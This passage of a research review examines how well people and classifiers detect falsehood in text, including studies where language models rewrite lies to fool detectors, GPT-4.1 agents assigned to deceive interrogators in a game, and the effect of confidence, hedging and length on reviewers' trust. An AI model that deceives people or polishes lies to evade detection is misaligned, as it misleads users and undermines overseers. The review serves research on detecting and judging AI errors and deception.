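Machine learning has raised the figure somewhat. Loconte and colleagues reviewed 25 years of attempts to detect lies automatically from text and pooled 3,653 classification models. Average accuracy, adjusted to an even split of lies and truths, was 74.4%. They estimate that older methods based on counting categories of words reach 55%, and that trained people coding content by hand reach about 70%. Because such different approaches reach similar accuracy, Loconte and colleagues suggest a ceiling of 70–75%.

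More sophisticated methods did not help much. With other differences held constant, large language models did slightly worse than traditional techniques such as logistic regression (78.7% against 79.9%), while smaller language models trained for the task did somewhat better (83.4%). The large models the review names as examples, such as GPT-4.5 and Llama 2, are well behind current ones. Its ceiling therefore summarizes past results, and stronger models could exceed it.

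The quality of the labels is a bigger concern. Only 12% of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. In about a quarter, researchers inferred who was lying from indirect evidence, sometimes the opinions of human annotators. A classifier trained on those opinions learns what people find suspicious, so its accuracy measures how well it agrees with the annotators. Estimated accuracy also fell from 81% to 76% when researchers tested a model on a different dataset from the one used to train it.

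A classifier is trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled examples from the same source and can pick up patterns peculiar to that source, so the 74.4% average does not show what a person could achieve by reading carefully. Sporer and Ulatowska warn against comparing automatic classification with human judgement at all. The typical model can also do worse than a fixed answer. In a collection where 90% of the messages belong to one class, it would be right 83.6% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would be right 90% of the time.

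Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that much of the apparent success in detecting deception from language comes from quirks in how researchers collected the data. For their own datasets, they asked people to argue in writing for a given statement and report whether they believed it. They counted an argument as deceptive if it went against the writer's belief, whether or not the statement was true. In three datasets collected this way, two in German and one in English, the usual linguistic cues had almost no relationship with deception, and classifiers that did well on other datasets performed close to chance.

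This evidence against the memory theories is weaker than it appears, because the texts are arguments, and a person who argues for something they don't believe has no event to remember or invent. Reality Monitoring therefore gives no reason to expect less sensory detail from them. The researchers' comparison with existing English datasets is stronger evidence, because the cues that correlated with deception did so only weakly, and the useful ones changed from one dataset to the next. Loconte and colleagues report that 42% of the studies in their review concerned fake reviews and only 16% past experiences, so much of the research on automatic detection has not tested the kind of account in which detail best separates true from false.

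Even where true accounts are more detailed on average, people differ in how much detail they give. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research in which truthful people speaking a second language gave simpler, less detailed accounts that resembled lies. A fixed cut-off for detail would wrongly flag those speakers as lying more often than native speakers.

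## Whether these cues work on text from language models

The reasons for expecting true accounts to be more detailed than invented ones mostly don't apply to language models. A model asked when a bridge opened has no memory of the day, and it generates a wrong year by the same process as the right one. It can also add a name, a date and a street address in a few more words, and it usually lacks a human liar's reason to avoid checkable details.

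A cue could still be diagnostic for some other reason. Training might lead models to hedge when they are likely to be wrong, or an instruction to deceive might make a model evasive. Evasiveness might help readers detect lies, but an honest error involves no deception and can read exactly like a true answer.

### How models word their guesses

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each question had a complete version and a version that left out the thing it was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" A model that answers the second version has to guess who the chief is.

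When a question was missing information, the models asked for it or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, against 39.1% for complete questions. But their wording barely changed. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They pointed out the gap or stated whom they took the question to be about in only 5.7% of their answers to incomplete questions.

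Over both versions, models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so hedges carried some information. A reviewer who flagged every hedged answer and passed all the others would have a d′ of about 0.54 and an extremely trusting c of about +0.95, and would miss 75.3% of the wrong answers. The lack of a hedge is poor reassurance, because unhedged answers were still wrong 40.2% of the time, compared with 64.0% for hedged ones.

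Sadi and colleagues probably undercount hedges, because they put "likely" and "generally" in the same category as plain statements. They also told the models to answer concisely, which may have discouraged qualifications. They counted 60.8% of Gemma 4 31B's wrong answers as unhedged, compared with 82.5% of Nemotron 3 Super's, so a reviewer who has learned how far to trust one model's plain statements can't assume that another model's deserve the same trust.

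The subject of the question was a better guide to whether an answer was wrong than the wording of the answer. The models got 57.4% of specialist questions (medicine, law and common misconceptions) wrong, and 34.0% of general ones. Those rates imply that someone shown one wrong and one right answer, and told only which group each question came from, could pick out the wrong answer about 62% of the time. They would choose the answer to the specialist question, and guess if both questions came from the same group. The corresponding figure for the wording was 56%.

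### Whether hedges track accuracy when models use them freely

The hedges in that experiment were unprompted. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to include expressions of uncertainty in their answers. The researchers converted each expression into a probability using a table of 115 phrases, compiled from experiments in which people had said what such phrases mean to them. These probabilities were better than chance at predicting whether an answer was right in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, and worse than chance in the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics problems.

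One problem is that models and people attach different probabilities to the same phrase. Duan and colleagues found that models often use "possible" to express much less uncertainty than a person would. When they used each model's record of right and wrong answers to work out what probability each phrase should convey, the phrases predicted correctness about as well as methods that compare several answers to the same question. A reviewer might therefore learn to interpret one model's hedges, if the model uses them consistently.

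Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use each hedge at a consistent level of confidence. They studied 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they generated more answers to the same question and counted how many contradicted it. For each hedge, they then averaged the model's confidence in the sentences that used it. These averages differed from the model's confidence by 0.08 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1, on new questions from the same set, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on questions from a different set.

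Models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order across sets in large part because Liu and Cohan included sentences with no hedge as a separate category. Without that category, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A reviewer therefore learns more from whether a model hedged than from which hedge it used. Even the presence of a hedge relates to the model's confidence rather than its accuracy, since a model that repeats the same mistake every time counts as confident.

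Hedges can also help a reviewer only when a model uses them. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), two models made claims from their own knowledge, and the less certain the wording was, the less accurate the claims were. But the Qwen model used no hedge in 67% of its answers, compared with 29% for the Llama model.

### Detail in honest errors

Claims in longer answers from a model are slightly less likely to be accurate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words. An automated checker, which agreed with human fact-checkers on 89% of a sample, compared each claim with Wikipedia and then, if necessary, with Google results. The share of supported claims fell from 94.5% in the 100-word biographies to 90.5% in those of about 500 words. For 140 other subjects, such as viruses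 and musical styles, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

Accuracy fell mainly because the model ran out of the facts it had learned best and moved on to facts it had learned less well. The fall was larger when it kept writing about one subject than when it moved between several. Early errors had little effect on later accuracy. When the researchers planted a mistake in the first sentence, 91.2% of the later claims were accurate, compared with 90.8% in the unaltered biographies.

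Extra detail from a model is therefore at most a weak sign of error, whereas in human accounts it tends to go with truth. A drop of four percentage points is far too small to base a judgement on. The number of errors matters more in practice. The untouched biographies contained about 60 claims after the first sentence, so at that accuracy five or six of them were false. A reviewer who took the detail as a sign of reliability would accept those along with the rest.

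### Human lies that a model has rewritten

A person can also invent a story and have a language model improve it. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) studied this in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, using 243 true and 262 invented stories. The writers of the true stories described something that had happened to them in the past six months. The other writers received a two- or three-sentence summary of such an event and wrote about it as if it had happened to them. A language model then rewrote only the invented stories to make them seem truthful.

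In the first study, 981 people rated either how truthful or how detailed the stories were. Ratings of truthfulness didn't separate true from invented stories even before the rewriting (d = −0.07). After one version of the rewriting, people rated the invented stories as more truthful than the true ones (d = −0.25). Ratings of detail did separate the original stories (d = 0.30), though much less well than in the experiments on campus errands, but they no longer did so reliably after the model rewrote the invented stories.

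The second study dropped the truthfulness ratings and varied whether the model rewrote the lies to fool people or a simple computer classifier. When the model rewrote them for readers who would look for detail, the 302 participants rated the lies about as detailed as the truths (d = −0.04). When it rewrote them to fool the classifier, participants rated the truths as more detailed (d = 0.36). The classifier's accuracy fell to 51% on rewrites aimed at it but stayed at 63% on those aimed at people.

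The rewritten lies averaged 242 words and the truths 360, yet readers gave both almost the same rating for detail, which means they were not simply counting words. A separate group judged that the new versions followed from the original summaries as realistically as the old ones had, so the rewriting had not made them absurd.

These results undermine detail as a cue in a way that a change of tone could not. New details are new claims, so the model changed the content of the lies as well as their style. But inventing a checkable detail doesn't make it true. Kleinberg and colleagues note that, in research on human speakers, looking for verifiable details still works even when liars know about the method. The method does depend on someone being able to check those details.

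### Why model prose tends to look truthful

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and Llama 3.3 could rewrite stories to fool a classifier that labels them true or invented. The classifier had been trained on the same collection of stories and was right about 78% of the time. Each person or model run received one story, true or invented, and had up to ten tries at reversing the classifier's verdict, seeing its score after each try. In a further test, the model was asked to paraphrase the stories once, with no mention of deception.

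| Who rewrote the story | Lies that passed as true | Truths that passed as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| People, up to ten tries | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.3, up to ten tries | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3, first try | 53.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3, plain paraphrase | 35.4% | 0.8% |

The model was far better than people at making lies look true, but was almost unable to make truths look deceptive. Differences in Reality Monitoring scores, which are higher when a text has more of the features the theory associates with real experience, may explain why. People raised a story's score by 0.8 points on average when they wanted it to seem true and lowered it by 3.0 when they wanted it to seem deceptive. The model raised the score in both cases, by 2.3 and 2.6 points respectively.

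The plain paraphrases are the most troubling result for anyone who relies on such cues, because more than a third of the lies passed as truthful even though the paraphrases weren't written to deceive the classifier. An innocent request to tidy up a statement could have the same effect. If everyone writing a set of messages uses a model, nearly all the messages will have the marks of truthfulness, and the marks will no longer help separate true messages from false ones. The marks could even become signs of lying if it is mostly liars who use a model.

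The percentages apply to one classifier, not to human readers. Pfründer and colleagues also used only stories that the classifier had judged correctly with at least 80% confidence, so some of its scores would probably have fallen after any change to the text. Comparing a plain paraphrase with a first deliberate attempt to deceive avoids this problem, because both started from the same kind of story. The difference of 18 percentage points between them comes from the attempt to deceive.

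Lies that a model writes from scratch also differ in style from human lies. *Master of Deceit* (Trinh, Zarin and Rezapour, 2025) found that deceptive reviews and interview answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were wordier, more formal and richer in vocabulary than human lies. This difference helps to identify text written by a model but doesn't by itself separate a model's lies from its true statements.

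### RogueAI: an interrogation game with one deceptive agent

The best evidence that a model's lies can differ from its true statements comes from a detective game that Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *RogueAI*, ran for three days at an Italian science festival. Each player questioned two AI agents suspected of a crime, knowing that one of them was allowed to deceive. Both agents were copies of GPT-4.1, and neither could see the other's conversation. Players could ask each agent up to four questions before choosing which one to shut off. The three scenarios involved an offensive email, stolen bank credentials and a villain impersonating a superhero.

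Players chose correctly in 235 of 415 completed sessions, or 56.6%. The margin of error gives a range of about 52% to 61%, so they probably did a little better than guessing. Picking the deceptive member of a pair 56.6% of the time corresponds to a d′ of about 0.24, which is also the average for people judging human liars. Here, though, each judgement was based on a whole conversation.

Nothing the players did seems to have helped much. Those who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time. Players asked about a specific fact of the case, such as a timestamp or an access log, in 42.9% of sessions. They were right in 52.8% of those sessions and 59.5% of the others. Players who accused an agent outright were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those who didn't. Both differences could be due to chance. Candussio and colleagues suggest that accusers had often made up their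 minds already and gave the agent a chance to deny the accusation convincingly.

The deceptive agent nevertheless wrote differently from the truthful one:

| Average per answer | Truthful agent | Deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Answers with a hedge | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Question marks | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Ellipses | 0.004 | 0.024 |

A simple statistical classifier that compared the two agents on these four features picked the deceptive one 75.6% of the time (d′ of about 0.98). Questions the agents asked the player were the strongest signal, followed by hedges. Choosing the agent that wrote fewer words would have been right in 60.8% of sessions, more often than the players were.

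Candussio and colleagues describe this signal as one of style, and suggest that players missed it because they were probing what the agents claimed. By the rewriting test, however, evasiveness is partly a matter of content. An agent that answers a question with another question has avoided making a claim, and an editor could not turn its reply into a direct answer without adding one. A player could have noticed the evasion by asking whether the agent had answered the question, without paying attention to its tone.

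The failure of factual questions is weak evidence about content cues in general. Both agents knew the shared facts of the case, and players had no log or witness against which to check a reply. They could look only for a contradiction or an implausible story. A reviewer who can open the log is in a much better position to check replies.

Several features of the experiment may have made the signal stronger than it would be elsewhere. The role instructions told the deceptive agent to divert the investigation and the truthful one to explain anything it left out, so some of the deflection came from the instructions. All the conversations used one model, one language and three scenarios. The researchers tested the classifier on sessions left out of its training, but in those sessions the same model played the same roles, so the classifier may have learned how GPT-4.1 plays them. It was also trained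 on hundreds of games labelled with the answers, while the players had no training.

Another game offers some support for evasiveness as a mark of deception. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026), copies of Llama 3.2 played 1,100 games of a text version of *Among Us*, in which hidden impostors try to avoid being voted out. Another model, Gemini, labelled 91.2% of the deceptive statements as vague or noncommittal and 2.2% as outright falsehoods. These percentages don't show how often honest players were just as vague, which a reviewer would need to know before treating vagueness as a sign of deception.

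A model can also state a falsehood flatly. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters whose beliefs contradict established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Much as in *The MASK Benchmark*, they counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's usual answer. Playing a conspiracy theorist, one model called it "obvious" that the government had faked the Moon landing. The researchers had asked for a single short sentence that clearly implied yes or no, which left no room for evasion. The deceptive agents in the two games had to get past an interrogator or survive a vote, so their vagueness may come more from that situation than from lying itself.

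### Test sets that give the answer away

A cue can also look diagnostic because of how somebody assembled the messages. The current version of TruthfulQA, a widely used set of questions about common misconceptions, pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one for each of its 790 questions. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart from six surface features of the answer: the number of negations, whether the answer opened with one, the rate of hedging, the number of words, the average word length and the variety of vocabulary. Without seeing the questions, the classifier was right 68.9% of the time.

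Most of this came from the count of negations, without which accuracy fell to 62.5%. The questions are about things that people wrongly believe, so the correct answer in this set is often a denial, although denials are no more likely than assertions to be true in general.

In some other sets, surface features distinguish true answers from false ones far more reliably. In the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a system can recognise invented answers, the false answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. The same six features would pick out the true answer from a random true-false pair 97% of the time. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, they were barely better than guessing, at 51%.

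So a reviewer could score 69% on TruthfulQA's answers without understanding any of them, by noticing how often the right one is a denial. A score shows that the reviewer can recognise falsehood only to the extent that it exceeds what surface features alone can achieve on the same messages. Feedback makes the problem worse, because a reviewer who learns the answer after each item may pick up a rule that works only on that test.

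Namjoo and colleagues tested such a rule by having a language model write 131 new pairs in which the true answers were bare assertions and the false ones had the negations, hedges and greater length typical of true answers in TruthfulQA. The classifier based on the six features got every pair wrong. A second classifier, which also had access to meaning through the internal representations of Llama-3.2-3B, chose correctly in only 26.7% of pairs when trained on the full TruthfulQA, and in 45.0% when trained on 476 pairs from which the researchers had removed most of the surface differences.

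The researchers also asked the model to write another 131 pairs naturally. On these, predictions based on the six features were right 59.5% of the time after training on the full set and 67.9% after training on the cleaned one. The true and false answers that a model writes on request may therefore differ on the surface even when nobody deliberately adds a difference. Teaching reviewers to look for this difference would be rash, because the pairs are so few and were all written for the same experiment.

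Detectors that read a model's internal activity instead of its text have a similar weakness. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight of them on material in which truth was separated from things that usually accompany it, such as following instructions, and each failed at least one test. The classifier in RogueAI has not yet been tested this way, for example with a truthful agent that hesitates and a deceptive one that answers directly.

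### Which cues fit which kind of falsehood

The results are easier to compare when expressed as the chance that a cue would pick out the false member of a true-false pair, where guessing would give 50%.

| Kind of falsehood | Cue | Chance of picking the false one | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest errors by five open-weight models | Certainty of the wording | 56% | Sadi and colleagues |
| Honest errors by five open-weight models | Specialist question | about 62% | Calculated from Sadi and colleagues |
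| Lies written by people | Less detail | 58% | Kleinberg and colleagues |
| The same lies, rewritten by a model for human readers | Less detail | 50% | Kleinberg and colleagues |
| Deception by GPT-4.1 under questioning | Fewer words | 61% | Candussio and colleagues |
| Deception by GPT-4.1 under questioning | Questions back, hedges, ellipses and length combined | 76% | Candussio and colleagues |

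For honest errors, a hedge is a modest reason to check an answer. The absence of hedges is hardly a reason to trust the answer, and detail is not a reason either. The difficulty of the question deserves at least as much attention as the wording of the answer, and reviewers will usually have to look up a claim to find out whether it is true.

Evasiveness is the most promising cue to deception by a model, but only when someone is questioning the model and it has a reason to avoid the subject. The evidence comes from models assigned a deceptive role in a game, so it is unclear whether models that deceive for other reasons would also be evasive. Detail is largely untested as a cue to deception by models, because none of these experiments asked people to rate it in lies that a model had composed itself. When a model has polished a human's lie, neither impressions of truthfulness nor ratings of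 detail are reliable, which leaves verifiable details as the remaining cue.

Hedges were more common both in the honest errors of the open-weight models and in the answers of the deceptive agent in RogueAI. A reviewer can therefore treat a hedge as slight evidence that an answer is false, but it doesn't help them tell whether the answer is mistaken or deceptive.

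## How confidence, hedging and length change reviewers' judgements

Players of RogueAI overlooked a difference in style that could have helped them. Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of reacting to a style that has little to do with whether an answer is true. Researchers study this by changing how an AI presents its answers and measuring how people respond. A change of style can affect people's criterion, their sensitivity or both, and studies that measure only how much people say they trust an AI can't separate the two effects.

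### Confidence

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports what seems to be the first experiment on assertive style in AI output. The researchers had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They gave the models a hidden instruction to write in an assertive, tentative, complex or simple style, and also collected answers written without a style instruction. Separate groups of crowdworkers marked errors in the 1,500 answers, rated their quality, and rated how assertive and complex they were. The researchers checked about 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

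| Style | Answers in which crowdworkers reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one | Most errors the crowdworkers could have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

These figures leave out refusals. The last column divides the crowdworkers' rate by the researchers' rate, so it shows the share of errors the crowdworkers would have caught if all their reports were right.

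Crowdworkers caught at most 9% of the factual errors in assertive answers. They also reported more errors in tentative answers than in answers written without a style instruction, although the researchers found fewer in the tentative ones. The crowdworkers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so tone seems to matter even when reviewers are free to look things up.

The crowdworkers seem to have shifted their criterion, reporting errors more readily when an answer sounded unsure. But their sensitivity may have changed too, because the published rates don't show whether the crowdworkers and researchers objected to the same answers.

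The experiment also did not isolate tone, because the style instruction changed the content of the answers too. When asked for a sloe gin recipe in the tentative style, one model replied that it knew little about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24% in this style. The remaining answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

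The error rates the researchers found are also uncertain. The percentages would fit 6 errors in 48 tentative answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Chance less easily explains why the crowdworkers missed most of the errors in assertive answers.

Complex language, by contrast, barely changed how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported. Assertiveness also correlated more strongly with their ratings of overall quality (0.68, against 0.53 for complexity), which matters to developers who train models on such ratings. The correlation doesn't show whether assertive wording made answers seem better or good answers seemed more assertive.

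The models in that experiment are long out of date, but people also responded strongly to expressions of confidence in later studies. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it. Only 4% relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 88% for "I'm sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Phrases with similar meanings sometimes had quite different effects. For example, 52% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm pretty sure it's", compared with 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

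A model can also state its confidence separately from its answer. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), some of the 1,364 participants answered questions, saw a model's answer and could then revise their own. Among those who saw only the model's answer, accuracy rose from 63.0% to 69.0%, and average confidence in their own answers rose from 66.7% to 77.7%. Among those who also saw the model's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 69.9% and confidence from 68.5% to 84.5%. The stated confidence added about 1.5 percentage points to the gain in accuracy and 5 points to the gain in confidence.

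Stated confidence can sometimes help reviewers. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research on older AI systems in which showing confidence as a percentage improved people's performance and helped them judge when to trust the system. It also cites evidence that people find these numbers hard to interpret and act on. A confidence number can help reviewers tell right answers from wrong ones only if it is higher for the right ones.

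### Hedging

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is the cleanest test of hedging because it varied only the opening of an answer. Its 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four questions and wrong on four. One group saw no hedges. A second group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" on half the answers, and a third saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about whether the answer was right.

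Participants who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often than those who saw none (74.8% against 80.9%) and gave more correct answers (72.8% against 63.9%). Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. People without the AI gave the most correct answers (74.2%), but half of this AI's answers were wrong.

Kim and colleagues also separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. In the table below, rejecting the AI's answer counts as a flag. The values of d′ and c are approximate because they come from averages that the researchers estimated with a statistical model.

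| Group and answer | Accepted right answers | Rejected wrong answers | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges shown | 88.5% | 33.0% | 0.76 | +0.82 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% | 1.26 | +0.79 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% | 1.29 | +0.59 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% | 1.18 | +1.04 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% | 0.91 | +0.50 |

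Hedging led people to reject more wrong answers, as it should, but also more right ones. First-person hedges increased rejection of wrong answers by 8.4 percentage points and of right answers by 3.0. For impersonal hedges, the increases were 15.2 and 11.7 points. Within each group, hedging lowered trust but didn't make people noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The first-person group was still more sensitive than the group that saw no hedges, even on unhedged answers. Seeing some hedges may have made people more careful with the rest. Participants could also look things up, and in this group 34.1% reported searching the internet for hedged answers and 23.0% for unhedged ones, so the higher sensitivity may come from checking the answers rather than reading them more carefully. The analysis that separated right from wrong answers was exploratory, so the difference between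 groups needs replication.

Participants' explanations suggest why grammatical person might matter. Those who saw first-person hedges were more likely to blame the AI's limitations (20.7% versus 7.4%), while those who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting sources or a difficult question. Someone who thinks a question is inherently difficult may see less reason to distrust the system that answered it.

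Other ways of expressing uncertainty have had mixed results. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI-generated search answers to 4,927 US adults. Some participants saw coloured highlighting that marked how confident the AI was in parts of the text, and this lowered their trust whether the confidence marked was high or low. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people who saw structured warnings about the risks of using AI for health information rated their trust at 2.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.13 for those who did not. These averages can't show whether the warnings helped anyone recognise a wrong answer.

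Marking uncertainty may discourage checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty marks on individual tokens (words or parts of words), on the relations an answer described, and on the whole answer. Marks on tokens made people agree with the AI more often without helping them detect errors. Marks on relations made people click fewer links and search the web less. They may have relied on the marks instead of checking. In the medical experiment, by contrast, first-person hedges led more people to search.

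Evidence from ordinary use is weaker but suggests that hedges can prompt questions. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 exchanges in which users replied to a chatbot's answer. Hedges were slightly more closely associated with users asking for evidence or confirmation than with users disputing the answer. The researchers did not check whether the answers were true. They also did not control when the chatbot hedged, so the association may reflect the kinds of questions that led to hedging.

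### Length and explanations

Longer explanations make people more confident in an answer without helping them judge whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and participants saw the model's explanation but not its internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured that confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer. For short-answer questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

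The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones far better than people's estimates did. When one right answer was compared with one wrong answer, internal confidence was higher for the right one 75–78% of the time, while people's estimates were higher for the right one only 59–60% of the time (a d′ of about 0.32 to 0.37). On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers selected questions to cover a wide range of internal confidence, so the gap could differ on an ordinary workload.

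A second experiment varied the confidence expressed in the model's output (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and the length of the explanation (long, short or none). The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. People were more confident in an answer when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer.

The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates favoured the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Longer explanations contain more reasoning as well as more words, so the experiment does not show which made people more confident. Either way, length is a poor reason to trust an answer, because claims in longer model answers are slightly less accurate.

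Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. In these cases people overestimated the models less and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hedges can therefore improve sensitivity when they depend on something related to accuracy. The hedges in the medical experiment were random, so they could not improve it.

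In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also had to choose an answer themselves. Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved their judgements of the model but did not make their own answers more accurate. Most of them lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

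The kind of explanation may matter as much as its length. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers and earned a small bonus for every correct judgement. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw an argument for it, a third saw arguments for and against it, a fourth saw the model's full reasoning trace (the text it generates while working towards an answer), and a fifth saw a summary of that trace.

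| What accompanied the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | +0.18 |
| An argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | +0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | +0.19 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | +0.22 |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | +0.39 |

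Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this only in part. The one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%, but the full trace did not increase it, and the group that saw the full trace had the highest d′. Both the trace and the one-sided argument made people more trusting, while the two-sided explanation left the criterion almost unchanged.

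The study is too small to rank the explanations. With about 100 right and 100 wrong answers per group, each d′ has a margin of error of roughly 0.35, so even the gap between the highest and the lowest could be due to chance.

People judged answers less accurately when they found the explanatory trace helpful. When they found it helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgements were right. When they did not, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were right. Traces that people disliked led to wrong answers more often, so their dissatisfaction was a useful warning in this case.

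### Warmth and authority

A friendly tone can also lead people to accept wrong answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was either warm or neutral. Each person saw three right answers and three wrong ones, with the wrong ones assigned to questions at random. Participants could consult other sources, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

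People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers, so people's sensitivity (their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones) may have fallen. If warmth had only made people more trusting, they should have agreed with right answers more often too. Some people always checked answers and others never did, and whether they checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots.

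An authoritative tone does not always produce misplaced trust. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested chatbots with different personas on community health workers in India. Overall, the workers followed 84.7% of right answers and 58.7% of wrong ones. With a persona that sounded like a friendly colleague, they accepted right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. With one that sounded like the health department, they trusted 90.5% of the right answers and only 9.1% of the wrong ones.

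According to the study, the difference arose because a friendly confirmation let the workers carry on without stopping to think, while the official tone interrupted their routine and prompted them to reflect. The percentages would fit counts as small as 19 out of 21 and 1 out of 11, so the difference may rest on very few answers. The health department persona also suggested a different source, which could affect trust regardless of tone. Even so, the result suggests that experienced reviewers may examine an authoritative statement more closely when they know the subject.

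### Citations

People trust an answer more when it has citations, but the number of citations doesn't seem to matter. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people rated answers with one citation as more trustworthy than answers with none, but they didn't reliably rate answers with five citations higher than answers with one.

Studies disagree about whether people notice bad citations. Li and Aral found that invented or broken reference links increased trust about as much as valid ones. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. The results may differ because a source on an unrelated subject looks out of place at once, whereas an invented link can look convincing until someone opens it.

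Many people do not open the sources an AI links to. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64–72% of the answers, but they clicked a link for only 31–35%. One participant said they assumed an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with the AI. To find out whether reviewers checked a source, an analyst should therefore record their clicks as well as ask them.

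Chatbots often refer to evidence without giving a way to find it. Biswas and Lin detected phrases that appealed to research, experts or another outside authority in 31.9% of the answers they analysed, but a written web address in only 1.33%. A phrase like "research shows" may make a claim sound well supported even though it doesn't identify a source that a reviewer could check.

### Fluency and dense answers

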